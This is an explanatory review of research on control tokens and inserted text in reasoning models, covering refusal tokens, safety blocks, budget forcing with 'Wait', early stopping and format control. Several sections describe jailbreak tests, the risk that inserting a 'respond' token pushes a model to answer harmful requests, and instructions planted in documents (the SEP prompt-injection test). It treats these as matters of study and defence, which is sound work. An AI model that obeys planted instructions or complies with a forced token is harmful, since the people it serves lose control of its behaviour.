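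The token doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse or answer as directed. After "refuse", the model refused in 1,019 of 1,048 cases; after "respond", it answered in 277 of 323. In some of the mismatches, the model disclaimed having opinions and then answered anyway. The evidence on dangerous requests is also limited, because the model already refused 99.2% of the unsafe ones without the tokens, and the tests included no deliberate attacks. Anyone who can insert "respond" can push the model towards answering, so Jain and colleagues advise against giving API users access to the token.

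### A safety analysis that opens only for risky requests

A refusal token makes the model decide before it has written anything. In *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model decide after reasoning but before answering. They had noticed that reasoning models often produce harmful answers they can recognise as risky afterwards. When they showed a distilled Llama 8B model the attacks that had worked on it, together with its own reasoning, it identified the risk in 44.79% of cases on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and in 69.70–87.50% on three sets of direct ones. These figures cover only successful attacks, so they don't show how often the model would wrongly flag harmless requests.

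The researchers built their training data from the model's own output. The model first reasoned about each request as usual. For risky requests, the researchers then gave it the request and its reasoning, told it to check both, and had it write a marked safety block and a new answer. In the block, the model assesses whether the request is risky, whether its reasoning took the risk into account, and how to answer. The fine-tuning set had 20,000 harmful or disguised requests with the block and 10,000 ordinary ones without it, so the model also learned when to leave it out.

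A second stage sampled four replies to each of 20,000 disguised requests, scored them, and trained the model to prefer the best to the worst wherever the scores differed enough. The score was

R = F·S·(u + v + a) + F·(1 − S)·b + (1 − F)·S·c, with a > b > c.

F is 1 if the answer is safe, S is 1 if the block is present, u is 1 if the reasoning deals with safety thoroughly, and v is 1 if the block does. A safe answer always scores higher than an unsafe one, but an unsafe answer still gets some credit for containing the block.

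Across four models, average harmful compliance fell from 16.22% to 3.63% on direct requests and from 27.21% to 7.79% on disguised ones. The average score on general tests (0.7654 to 0.7637) and the over-refusal rate (3.50% to 3.60%) hardly changed. The block appeared for nearly all risky requests and almost never for general ones. With SafePath, which trains a short safety primer at the start of the reasoning, harmful compliance was 10.72% on direct requests and 19.95% on disguised ones, and over-refusal rose to 7.00%.

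The averages hide a large difference between models.

| Model | Harmful compliance, AdvBench (direct) | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak (disguised) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.92% → 0.38% | 42.80% → 23.20% | 3.2% → 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.85% → 1.73% | 35.40% → 27.10% | 1.6% → 3.2% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 35.19% → 4.42% | 49.90% → 17.75% | 4.0% → 2.4% |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 26.15% → 0.58% | 32.45% → 1.45% | 5.2% → 6.8% |

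Qwen3-32B still fulfilled more than a quarter of the WildJailbreak requests, even though its training requests came from the same collection. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the block. Miao and colleagues didn't compare their models with ones trained on the same requests and safe answers without the block, and one rival method used only 1,000 examples.

### Introductory phrases in fine-tuning data

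Developers usually delete openings such as "Certainly! Here's a clear explanation" from fine-tuning data because they think these phrases add nothing. In *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (January 2026), Tomar, Nakov and Wang suspected that such phrases might act like untagged control tokens. They fine-tuned three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on 617 to 1,000 examples per task and included one of five stock phrases in 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples. The table compares the 0% and 100% conditions. Its figures are percentages of correct answers, except for JailbreakBench, where they are percentages of safe answers.

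| Model | GSM8K (maths) | JailbreakBench (safety) | MBPP (coding) | TruthfulQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 65.7 → 72.3 | 53.3 → 61.0 | 49.5 → 50.0 | 56.5 → 47.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 87.7 → 88.0 | 50.3 → 55.3 | 45.0 → 37.5 | 43.5 → 39.0 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 55.0 → 51.7 | 44.7 → 48.7 | 31.0 → 30.0 | 31.5 → 23.5 |

The maths result is weak. It depends mostly on one model, tested on 300 questions after a single training run, and a gain of 6.7 points is about 1.8 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. The same model lost a point on a second maths test. The safety gain on JailbreakBench and the loss on multiple-choice TruthfulQA look more solid because each appeared in all three models at all three proportions. Safety on WildChat, a set of real users' chats, started above 93% and showed no clear trend.

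Tomar and colleagues attribute the effects to the phrases' high training loss. A token's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. In the maths data, "Certainly" had an average loss of 12.60, compared with 2.07 for all tokens. They argue that higher loss produces larger gradients, and so larger changes to the model's weights, which is how a few words can have an outsized influence. They logged gradient sizes during training but did not report them.

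The arithmetic gives this only limited support. The gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token, so it cannot exceed 1. It is about 0.87 for a token with a loss of 2.07 and almost exactly 1 for a loss of 12.60, so six times the loss gives a gradient only about 14% larger. The phrases could still receive more than their share, because tokens that the model already predicts well get much smaller gradients. The gradient on the weights also depends on the layers below. The losses are also odd, because guessing at random from 150,000 tokens gives a loss of 11.9, and a stock phrase that recurs throughout training should soon have a lower loss than that.

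Another problem is that the study describes the phrase as coming before the request rather than the answer. Many training set-ups ignore the loss on requests, and in that case the phrase would produce no gradient of its own.

The results also fit the explanation poorly. In the coding data, "Certainly" had a loss of 10.82 against an average of 1.80, about the same ratio as in maths, yet coding didn't improve. A version of the phrases with words such as "revised", which had a loss of 11.22 in maths, raised GSM8K accuracy in four comparisons and lowered it in five. A direct test would keep the phrases but exclude them from the loss. If the safety gain remained, gradients from the phrases couldn't be the cause.

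### Trained tokens compared with ordinary words

Unlike an inserted word, a trained token requires labels, computing time and access to the weights. Training CTRL took about two weeks on 256 processor cores, and pause tokens required a new pretraining run to work well. Later methods need less computing time because they start from a model that is already trained. Miao and colleagues, for example, trained only a small set of added weights on one machine with eight graphics processors.

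A trained token is also limited to the distinctions in its training data. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used CTRL as a comparison and needed codes for seven topics, but CTRL had none for military topics or space. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) makes the same objection to conditional training in general, and also cites the effort of building the dataset. Ordinary words depend on training data too, but nobody chose their associations, so an operator has to discover them by experiment.

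Training with control tokens can make a model depend on them. Goyal and colleagues' pause-trained models did worse than ordinary models when given no pause tokens. *Aligning language models with human preferences* reports that models trained with markers for good and bad text lost some general ability, and suggests that text without the markers had become unfamiliar to them.

The closest thing to a direct comparison of reliability is between trained pause tokens and plain full stops, and the pause tokens worked better in a one-billion-parameter model. Jain and colleagues didn't test whether their refuse token is more reliable than a forced "I can't help with that", and the same question arises for a learned token that replaces "Wait" to prolong reasoning. A dedicated token does have one practical advantage over a word, because serving software can remove it from user input, while "Sure" and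 "Wait" have to stay available for ordinary use.

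## Do inserted tokens make models reason longer and better?

Inserted tokens reliably change how long a model reasons. If software suppresses the marker that closes the thinking block, the model has to keep writing, but the extra reasoning doesn't always improve the answer. A few insertions raise small models' accuracy by a few points on easier maths problems but often make no difference on competition problems, and accuracy falls after many insertions.

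### Budget forcing and the s1 experiment

Budget forcing, the method of Muennighoff and colleagues, has one rule for prolonging reasoning and one for cutting it off. With a limit of B reasoning tokens and an allowance of C forced continuations, it works like this:

1. If the model chooses the closing marker and has had fewer than C forced continuations, the software discards the marker, appends "Wait" and lets the model go on. After C continuations, the marker stays and the model answers.
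2. If the reasoning reaches B tokens first, the software adds the closing marker itself, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model answers with what it has.

An operator can also base the first rule on a minimum number of tokens instead of a number of continuations. Neither rule depends on the content of the reasoning, so the software interrupts the model whether it has just found the right answer or gone wrong.

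In January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues tested forced continuations on s1, a 32-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions to questions chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. On the 2024 AIME competition, the model scored 50.0% when it stopped on its own and 56.7% when forced to continue. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same experiment, explains that the three longest settings came from blocking the closing marker two, four and six times. Accuracy had levelled off by the six-block setting.

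That AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain was two correct answers, from 15 to 17. If only two results changed, and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, both would be gains a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that the method can lengthen reasoning on demand, but it is weak evidence that the added reasoning helps.

Muennighoff and colleagues also defined a scaling metric, the average slope of accuracy against token budget over every pair of budgets tested. For *n* budgets, with f(a) as the accuracy at budget a,

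Scaling = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ [f(b) − f(a)] / (b − a), summed over all pairs with a < b.

Suppose a model scores 30% with 1,000 tokens, 42% with 2,000 and 46% with 4,000. The slopes, in points per thousand tokens, are 12 between the first two budgets, 2 between the last two and 5.3 between the first and last. Their average is 6.4. Every pair counts equally, however far apart the budgets are, so the average can be positive even when a steep rise between two small budgets is followed by a long decline.

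### A fixed "Wait" and a learned replacement

Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) ran a much less noisy test in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*. They used three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem, 16 to each MATH-500 problem and 6 to each problem in a corrected version of GSM8K. They also asked whether a control token trained for this purpose would work better than "Wait".

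The new token's embedding started as a copy of the one for "Wait". Reinforcement learning then adjusted only that list of numbers. A sampled answer earned one point for being correct and another for being in the expected format. Training took about five days per model on eight graphics processors and allowed only one forced continuation per question. The table gives accuracy, in percent, with up to three continuations and a limit of 9,216 tokens. Each cell shows the results with no forcing, then with "Wait", then with the learned token.

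| Test | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 / 80.1 / 83.7 | 88.8 / 91.7 / 94.9 | 78.4 / 84.9 / 93.8 |
| MATH-500 | 79.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 | 89.4 / 92.2 / 92.9 | 79.6 / 86.0 / 90.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.9 / 23.9 / 24.1 | 46.1 / 47.2 / 46.8 | 35.7 / 38.4 / 41.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 / 23.5 / 22.4 | 36.4 / 36.8 / 36.1 | 29.3 / 30.3 / 30.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and common sense) | 45.7 / 47.6 / 47.7 | 71.1 / 73.9 / 74.8 | 79.7 / 82.0 / 83.7 |

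The standard errors are all below one point. "Wait" helped every model on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, and the learned token usually helped more, with the biggest gain in the Llama model. On AIME, only the Llama model improved clearly, and only on the 2024 problems. Ringel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of AIME, where the models already wrote at length. The token limit may also contribute, because a model that reaches it before trying to stop never gets a forced continuation.

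The choice of words also mattered. "Hmm" did about as well as "Wait", and "Alternatively" helped less. A word that often begins a check in the model's own reasoning worked better than an explicit instruction to check. "Critique your previous step and try again" made little difference and lowered the smallest model's GSM8K score from 78.1% to 76.1%.

The learned token can have the same effect. One GSM8K question asks how much a farmer earns in a week from 252 eggs a day at $2 a dozen. The smallest model first got $7,938. After the token, it continued with "no, let me try that again" and found the right answer, $294.

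The grading method changed these results more than "Wait" did. Many maths tests use software that looks for the answer in a marked box and counts anything else as wrong. Under that method, the smallest model scored 66.0% on GSM8K with no forcing, 62.9% with "Wait" and 80.9% with the learned token. When Ringel and colleagues had a second language model grade the answers the software couldn't find, "Wait" added 2 points instead of losing about 3, and the learned token added 5.6 instead of nearly 15. Most of the learned token's apparent gain came from putting the answer in the box, which its training had rewarded. Any accuracy curve that relies on strict answer matching could contain the same error.

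### What happens after many insertions

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) went beyond three continuations and kept adding "Wait" to the output of the same three distilled models, up to the models' limit of 32,000 tokens. Every model's accuracy rose at first and then fell on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

When the smallest model stopped by itself on GSM8K, it averaged 385 reasoning tokens and got 82.2% right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens but fell to 70.3% at 15,980. On MATH-500, it started at 83.2% with 2,657 tokens, gained about 1.5 points by 4,983 and fell to 78.3% by 16,109. Applied to the three GSM8K results, the scaling metric gives a gain of 1.7 points per thousand tokens, even though the last score is 12 points below the first.

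In one example, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise the house's value by 150%. Without intervention, the model correctly calculated a profit of $70,000. It gave the same answer after 5,000 tokens of forced reasoning, but by 12,000 tokens its answer had changed to a loss of $10,000.

Ghosal and colleagues also forced reasoning to stop at an exact length, and some of the errors came from stopping the model mid-step. Asked to simplify √242, the model had the answer, 11√2, within 256 tokens. With 2,048 tokens, it was rechecking the factors when the software stopped it at "242 = 2 *", and it gave 2 as its final answer.

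### Is the early gain real?

Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gains are largely an illusion. They suggest that "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied, so that a few more land on the right one by luck. To illustrate this, they treat answers as numbers on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance σ². The reward follows another, with variance ρ², centred a distance d away. The expected reward is

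1 / √(2π(σ² + ρ²)) × exp(−d² / (2(σ² + ρ²))).

The expected reward is highest when σ² + ρ² = d². With d = 3 and ρ = 1, raising σ² from 1 to 8 increases the expected reward from 0.030 to 0.081, because more answers reach the region that earns a reward. Raising σ² to 99 reduces it to 0.038, because the answers are spread too widely. If the curves are already close together, more variance only lowers the expected reward.

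The formula shows that added randomness could produce a rise and a fall, but it can't establish that randomness was the cause. It assumes that the centre of the model's answers stays fixed, so it can't account for better reasoning, which would move that centre towards the right answer.

As evidence, the researchers report that entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of outcomes is, rises with length. In the smallest model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%. But an entropy of 3.0 is too high to reflect only disagreement about the answers. A model that is right 78.3% of the time would have to spread its errors over about 90,000 different wrong answers to reach it, or about 1,300 if the logarithm is base 2. The measure probably also includes differences in wording, which matter much less.

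Results from Ringel and colleagues are also hard to explain by luck. On GSM8K, the smallest model was already right 78% of the time, so random changes to its answers should break more than they fix. With three continuations, the learned token corrected a wrong answer in about 7% of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 2%. Although this result is for the learned token rather than "Wait", it suggests that forced continuations can lead to real corrections. Forcing many continuations may also give the model more chances to abandon a correct answer.

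The comparison with parallel sampling doesn't depend on the variance explanation. Ghosal and colleagues used the same total number of tokens for several independent attempts at each question and took a majority vote. For the smallest model on GSM8K, 16,000 tokens is enough for about 40 attempts of ordinary length. Voting raised accuracy by 10.1 points over a single attempt, while using the tokens on "Wait" lowered it by 11.8, a gap of about 22 points.

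A 16,000-token budget is unfavourable for "Wait", though, because accuracy peaked near 1,100 tokens. At about 1,100 tokens, parallel sampling allows only two full attempts, and voting between two answers is no better than taking a single answer when ties are broken at random. Inserting "Wait" once or twice may therefore be the better use of a small budget. Voting also needs answers that software can compare, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays.

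We can't use the chart in *Continually self-improving AI* to answer the question for s1, because the chart's parallel samples came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that Muennighoff and colleagues started from, rather than from s1 itself.

Ghosal and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and later work often uses the same small models. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), for example, compares its method with budget forcing on the two distilled Qwen models. It remains unclear how many insertions it takes to lower a much larger model's accuracy.

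### Cutting reasoning short

Models can often answer correctly well before they stop reasoning, and budget forcing's second rule uses this. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on Qwen3.5-4B. When the model reached its reasoning limit without an answer, the software closed the thinking block, added a cue such as "Final Answer:" and allowed a short reply. Ordinary decoding had the same total token budget, including the tokens reserved for the reply. The table shows accuracy in percent, with ordinary decoding first and forced answers second.

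| Reasoning limit | AIME 2024 and 2025 | GPQA-Diamond (science, multiple choice) | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.6 → 9.4 | 4.0 → 60.3 | 5.3 → 19.8 |
| 8,000 tokens | 5.6 → 21.7 | 31.3 → 66.8 | 19.6 → 29.5 |
| 16,000 tokens | 34.4 → 45.6 | 69.5 → 75.8 | 28.8 → 36.4 |
| 32,000 tokens | 65.0 → 69.4 | 78.1 → 77.3 | 42.7 → 48.4 |

Forced answers scored higher than ordinary responses at every token limit except the largest one on GPQA-Diamond. Much of the difference arose because unfinished responses scored zero. On GPQA-Diamond at 4,000 tokens, about 96% of ordinary responses were unfinished, so they scored only 4.0%, compared with 60.3% for forced answers. Guessing among the four choices would have scored about 25%, which is a fairer baseline than 4.0%. Forced answers scored well above that, so the early reasoning clearly contained useful work.

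AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess is almost never right. A forced answer after 4,000 tokens was right 9.4% of the time, compared with 79.4% at 64,000. The accuracy lost by cutting reasoning short therefore depends heavily on the task.

An empty thinking block, as in ThinkLess, sets the limit on thinking tokens to zero. This removes all the hidden reasoning, but the model can still work through the problem in its visible answer if the operator allows enough tokens. An empty block is then less restrictive than forcing an answer of only a few tokens, though it can shift token use from the thinking block to the answer.

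Operators can also try to shorten reasoning by suppressing words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* argues that this makes reasoning more efficient, and it may do so when a model is rechecking an answer it already has. But suppression also removes useful checks, because distilled models mostly use "Wait" to begin a review or a correction. It doesn't guarantee shorter reasoning either, because a model can reconsider using different words.

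Controlling length by telling the model its limit is much harder. Zavidnyi and colleagues inserted a sentence at the start of Qwen3.5-4B's thinking block that gave it a budget of 4,000 tokens, but left the real limit at 64,000. Its average length on AIME fell only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400, and accuracy stayed at 76.1%. A sentence giving a budget of 16,000 tokens produced the same average length, so the size of the stated budget made no difference to it.

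### Stopping when the answer looks certain

A fixed limit on reasoning is too long for some questions and too short for others. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Nogueira, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses inserted text to decide when reasoning should stop. After every 1,000 reasoning tokens, the software adds "Final Answer:" and the opening of an answer box to a copy of the text, and the model fills in the box. If every answer token has a probability above a threshold, reasoning ends. Otherwise the model continues from the original text.

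Using the minimum makes the test cautious. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60 to the digits of 204, the certainty is 0.60, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a 14-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 14.31 correct with a fixed limit of 32,000 tokens. Stopping early at a certainty threshold of 0.99 lowered the average to 13.98, and a threshold of 0.96 lowered it to 13.41. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 22.17 to 21.89 at every threshold. So early stopping reduced accuracy a little, and it saved a modest number of tokens. At the 0.99 threshold, the 14B model saved just over two million tokens across 64 runs of the 30 problems, or only about 1,000 per attempt.

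The certainty score was more useful for deciding when not to answer. Nogueira and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Letting Phi-4 decline when its certainty stayed below 0.99 raised its total from 14.34 to 17.33. The 14B model gained less, rising from −1.38 to −0.78.

Average certainty kept rising as the models reasoned, even after the number of correct answers had levelled off. For the 14B model, correct answers rose steadily up to about 10,000 tokens, and gains were marginal after 25,000. Late in the reasoning, then, the models were mostly becoming more certain of answers they already had. Ghosal and colleagues measured the opposite, a growing spread, after repeated "Wait"s. The models and measures differ, so the contrast doesn't prove that forcing a model past its natural stopping point causes the uncertainty, but it fits that explanation.

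### After training under a token limit

Developers often cap answer length during reinforcement learning because long answers take a lot of compute to generate. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that a model can keep giving short answers after the cap is raised. After training with a 4,000-token cap, Qwen3.5-4B scored 34.8 points higher on AIME than the original model when both were limited to 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both were limited to 64,000. At the larger limit, the trained model used about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with 27,300 for the original.

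The researchers call this budget internalization. Above the training cap, the original model keeps writing more and improving, while the trained model's length and accuracy level off. They saw the same reversal on AIME in two other model families, Gemma and Nemotron, and in all 18 of their main training runs. All the models were small, with four to five billion active parameters.

Shortening the reasoning does less harm where long reasoning wasn't helping much. A version of Qwen trained with an 8,000-token cap used 4,560 tokens on GPQA-Diamond instead of 11,150, and at a limit of 64,000 tokens it scored only 2.2 points below the original. On LiveCodeBench, its average length fell from 38,320 tokens to 8,310, and its score dropped by one point.

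The treatment of unfinished answers mattered most. In standard training, an answer that hits the length cap scores zero, which discourages long reasoning even when it was going well. The table shows AIME accuracy in percent for different ways of training Qwen3.5-4B.

| Training | With 8,000 tokens | With 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 78.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, unfinished answers score zero | 50.4 | 56.5 |
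| Reinforcement learning, software forces an answer at the cap | 7.0 | 77.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions that ended within 4,000 tokens | 7.8 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning on longer solutions cut at 4,096 tokens, with a forced answer | 18.5 | 40.4 |

The training solutions in the last two rows are about the same length, and all of them reach the right answer. At the larger limit, training on solutions that ended naturally did not reduce the model's accuracy, but training on solutions cut short by budget forcing nearly halved it. Forcing an answer is a useful stopgap when the model is in use, but training on forced answers seems to teach the model to stop before it has finished. Forcing answers during reinforcement learning instead preserved accuracy at long budgets but lost the gain at short ones.

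If the trained model had simply learned to stop early, appending "Wait" should restore the lost accuracy. The researchers took the model trained with a 4,000-token cap, removed its closing marker and its answer, and appended "Wait" up to four times. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per question. Accuracy didn't change on AIME, but it rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the same treatment cut AIME accuracy by 36.1 points, presumably because it discarded finished answers and left too little room for new ones.

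Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself as well as moving the stopping point. The result only partly supports this, because the insertions added so little text. Even with them, the trained model averaged about 7,500 tokens on AIME, less than a third of what the original used. Inserting "Wait" four times didn't restore the lost accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model could recover it by reasoning at the original length.

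## Does inserted text improve instruction following and format?

Inserting an instruction at the start of a model's reasoning makes the model somewhat more likely to follow it, but repeating the instruction in the prompt gives most of that gain. The insertion has a clearer advantage when the model has to ignore instructions hidden in a document. A forced opening controls the format of only the start of the answer. Software can enforce a format throughout, but accuracy may drop if the model has to reason inside that format.

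### An instruction inside the thinking block

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes insertions into reasoning with a single function. It takes the prompt x and the reasoning so far, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁, and returns one of two results:

- "No change", in which case the model writes the next token as usual.
- A revised text r̃, which replaces the reasoning so far. The model then continues from r̃.

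In most cases, r̃ is the old reasoning plus a new sentence. The software adds the sentence when the reasoning ends with a trigger string, such as the marker that opens the thinking block, the marker that closes it, or the word "wait". Budget forcing also fits the definition, with the closing marker as the trigger. Inserting text at the start of the reasoning worked better than inserting it in the middle or at the end, so in the main experiments Thinking Intervention is a forced prefix in the thinking block.

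One example is a request for an itinerary without commas. A reminder would add "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." to the prompt. The intervention leaves the prompt unchanged and starts the thinking block with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." GPT-4o wrote the reminders by picking out the constraints in each request, and a short program rewrote them in the first person.

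The researchers tested this on IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts whose instructions a program can check. A response passes only if it follows every instruction in its prompt. According to the paper's main text, the insertion raised accuracy by 5.74 points for R1-Qwen-7B, 4.99 for R1-Qwen-14B and 6.65 for R1-Qwen-32B, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and by 2.96 for QwQ-32B. The full results below, in percent, imply a gain of 5.91 points for the 7B model.

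| Model | Original prompt | Reminder in prompt | Sentence in reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.1 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.8 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 70.4 | 72.8 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.4 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.6 | 62.8 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 79.9 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 82.4 |

The inserted sentence added 5.0 points on average. The reminder, which left the reasoning unchanged, added 3.9, about four-fifths as much, and worked better for the largest model. With 500 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap between the two methods is hard to distinguish from noise in any one model. Both methods also relied on GPT-4o to identify beforehand the constraints that the smaller model might miss.

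An inserted instruction can also shorten reasoning. The researchers opened the thinking block with a sentence about solving the problem "without thinking too much" and tested three models on 500 competition problems. Reasoning length fell by 24% in R1-Qwen-14B and 23% in R1-Qwen-32B, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points in both. In QwQ-32B, the inserted sentence shortened reasoning by only 4%, while a similar request in the prompt shortened it by 12%. Using both methods shortened the R1 models' reasoning by 38–39%.

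### Instructions hidden in data

A model that summarises a document should not follow instructions it finds there. The SEP test places an unrelated request, such as "Tell me what a book is primarily made of", inside the data for another task. Its robustness score is the percentage of responses that don't contain the answer to the planted request. The researchers used 500 SEP examples and opened the model's reasoning with a sentence about following instructions in the task block but not in the data block.

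| Model | Robustness, original prompt | Robustness, prompt with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% → 60.8% | 57.6% → 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% → 38.4% | 38.4% → 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% → 50.2% | 46.2% → 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% → 31.4% | 36.2% → 43.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 44.8% → 53.8% | 48.0% → 57.0% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 34.2% → 52.8% | 50.4% → 65.8% |

Each arrow shows the effect of adding the sentence to the reasoning. The gains are larger than on IFEval and remain when the prompt already has a reminder. But the reminder and the inserted sentence are worded differently here, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

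The insertion did little harm to ordinary work. With no planted request, a judge model's ratings of R1-Qwen-32B's answers rose from 81.8 to 82.0 out of 100 with the original prompt and fell from 81.2 to 80.9 with the reminder. Nor did the insertion simply make the model less likely to follow instructions. When the researchers moved the extra request into the task block, where the model should follow it, it followed the request in 91.6% of cases with the insertion and 92.8% without.

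A robustness of 66.4% means the planted answer still appeared in about a third of responses. The planted requests are also plain, harmless questions, and an attacker could write something more persuasive. A model can also score high on robustness because it has limited ability to follow the planted request at all, which is how the researchers explain R1-Qwen-7B's high starting score.

### What the attention maps can establish

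The researchers explain these gains by where the model directs its attention. They argue that a reasoning model attends mainly to its own reasoning, so an instruction placed there has more influence than the same instruction in the prompt. Their evidence is a case study of one harmful request, about how people made Molotov cocktails, using the final layer of R1-Qwen-14B. With "You are a safe assistant" in the prompt, later reasoning gave the sentence little attention and the model complied. With "I am a safe assistant" in the thinking block, the sentence received much more attention and the model refused. (The paper's wider safety tests also found more refusals.)

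An attention map, which shows the attention weights in one part of a model, can suggest a hypothesis, but these two maps cover texts of very different lengths. The compliant reasoning ran for many paragraphs, while the refusal took two sentences after the insertion. Attention weights add up to 1, so each token's average share falls as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, a six-token sentence would receive 10% of it in a 60-token text and 1% in a 600-token text. Part of the difference between the maps could therefore be a result of the refusal rather than its cause.

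Even a fair comparison of attention maps would not establish the cause. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, describes experiments in which setting the highest weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged, although high weights generally mattered more than low ones. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) summarises a reply defending attention as evidence, which found that the substitute weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. This debate largely concerned older and simpler models, but both sides changed the weights and measured the effect, which the Thinking Intervention case study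 didn't do.

Liu and colleagues ran such a test in their experiment on opening words, blocking attention to the first token and measuring the change in reasoning length. The equivalent here would be to block attention to the inserted sentence and see whether the refusals disappear. The IFEval results count against the strong version of the explanation, because a model that hardly attended to its prompt wouldn't gain 3.9 points from a reminder placed in it. A simpler account is that text beginning "I should avoid commas" usually continues with an attempt to avoid them, as Bayes' rule would predict.

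### Forcing the start of a formatted answer

Prefixes other than the opening brace from the earlier calculation can also help with format. Anthropic's older documentation recommended a role name in square brackets to help Claude stay in character through a long role-play.

A forced opening can also prevent an introduction such as "Sure, here is the answer:", which would make a strict parser reject otherwise valid JSON. IFEval's loose scoring gives a rough idea of how much this could help, because it strips introductions, closing remarks and font markup before checking a response. On the original prompts, the six models scored 2.8 to 4.6 points higher under loose scoring. Removing introductions alone could produce only part of that gain.

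To save time, a tester may score a multiple-choice question by comparing only the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out that the model may instead open with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is A". Suppose "I" has a probability of 95%, "B" 2% and "A" 1%. The tester records B, although the model's full response would have chosen A. A forced opening such as "The correct option is" makes a letter the natural next token, so the recorded letter is more likely to match the answer the model would give in full.

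After the prefix, though, the model can make mistakes, such as omitting a quotation mark or adding a comment after the closing brace. If each token has a 99.9% chance of keeping the JSON valid, a 200-token object will be valid only 82% of the time.

The opening can also force the model to answer before it reasons. The prefix `{"answer": "` does this, as does the multiple-choice opening, while `{"reason": "` lets the model work out the answer first. With a reasoning model, the operator should add the brace only after the thinking block has ended.

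### How a grammar differs from a prefix

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. At each step, grammar-constrained decoding blocks the tokens that would break those rules and rescales the rest, so an allowed token's new probability is

p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Zₜ,

where Zₜ is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. Unlike a forced brace, the grammar also prevents a missing quotation mark 100 tokens later. It still can't guarantee a complete object if the model reaches its token limit first.

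The rescaling can distort the model's choices because it is based only on the next token's probabilities. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the grammar allows both. After A, only 10% of the probability lies on valid continuations, while after B, all of it does. Sampling freely and discarding invalid answers would leave 6 answers starting with A for every 40 starting with B, so 13% would start with A. With rescaling, 60% still start with A, and the model has to continue them in ways it seldom would. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) traces the distortion of constrained decoding to this shortage of probability on valid continuations.

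But the distortion doesn't make any valid answer less likely than it was without a grammar. As Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Decoding*, the probability of a correct answer Y of *n* tokens becomes

P(Y | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

R is the reasoning that came before the answer. Each Z is at most 1, so the result can't be smaller than P(Y | x, R). In the example, valid answers starting with A rise from 6% to 60%, and those starting with B stay at 40%. The proof assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer, that the reasoning is the same with and without the grammar, and that a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. If the model has to reason inside the format, the grammar may change R, and accuracy could rise or fall.

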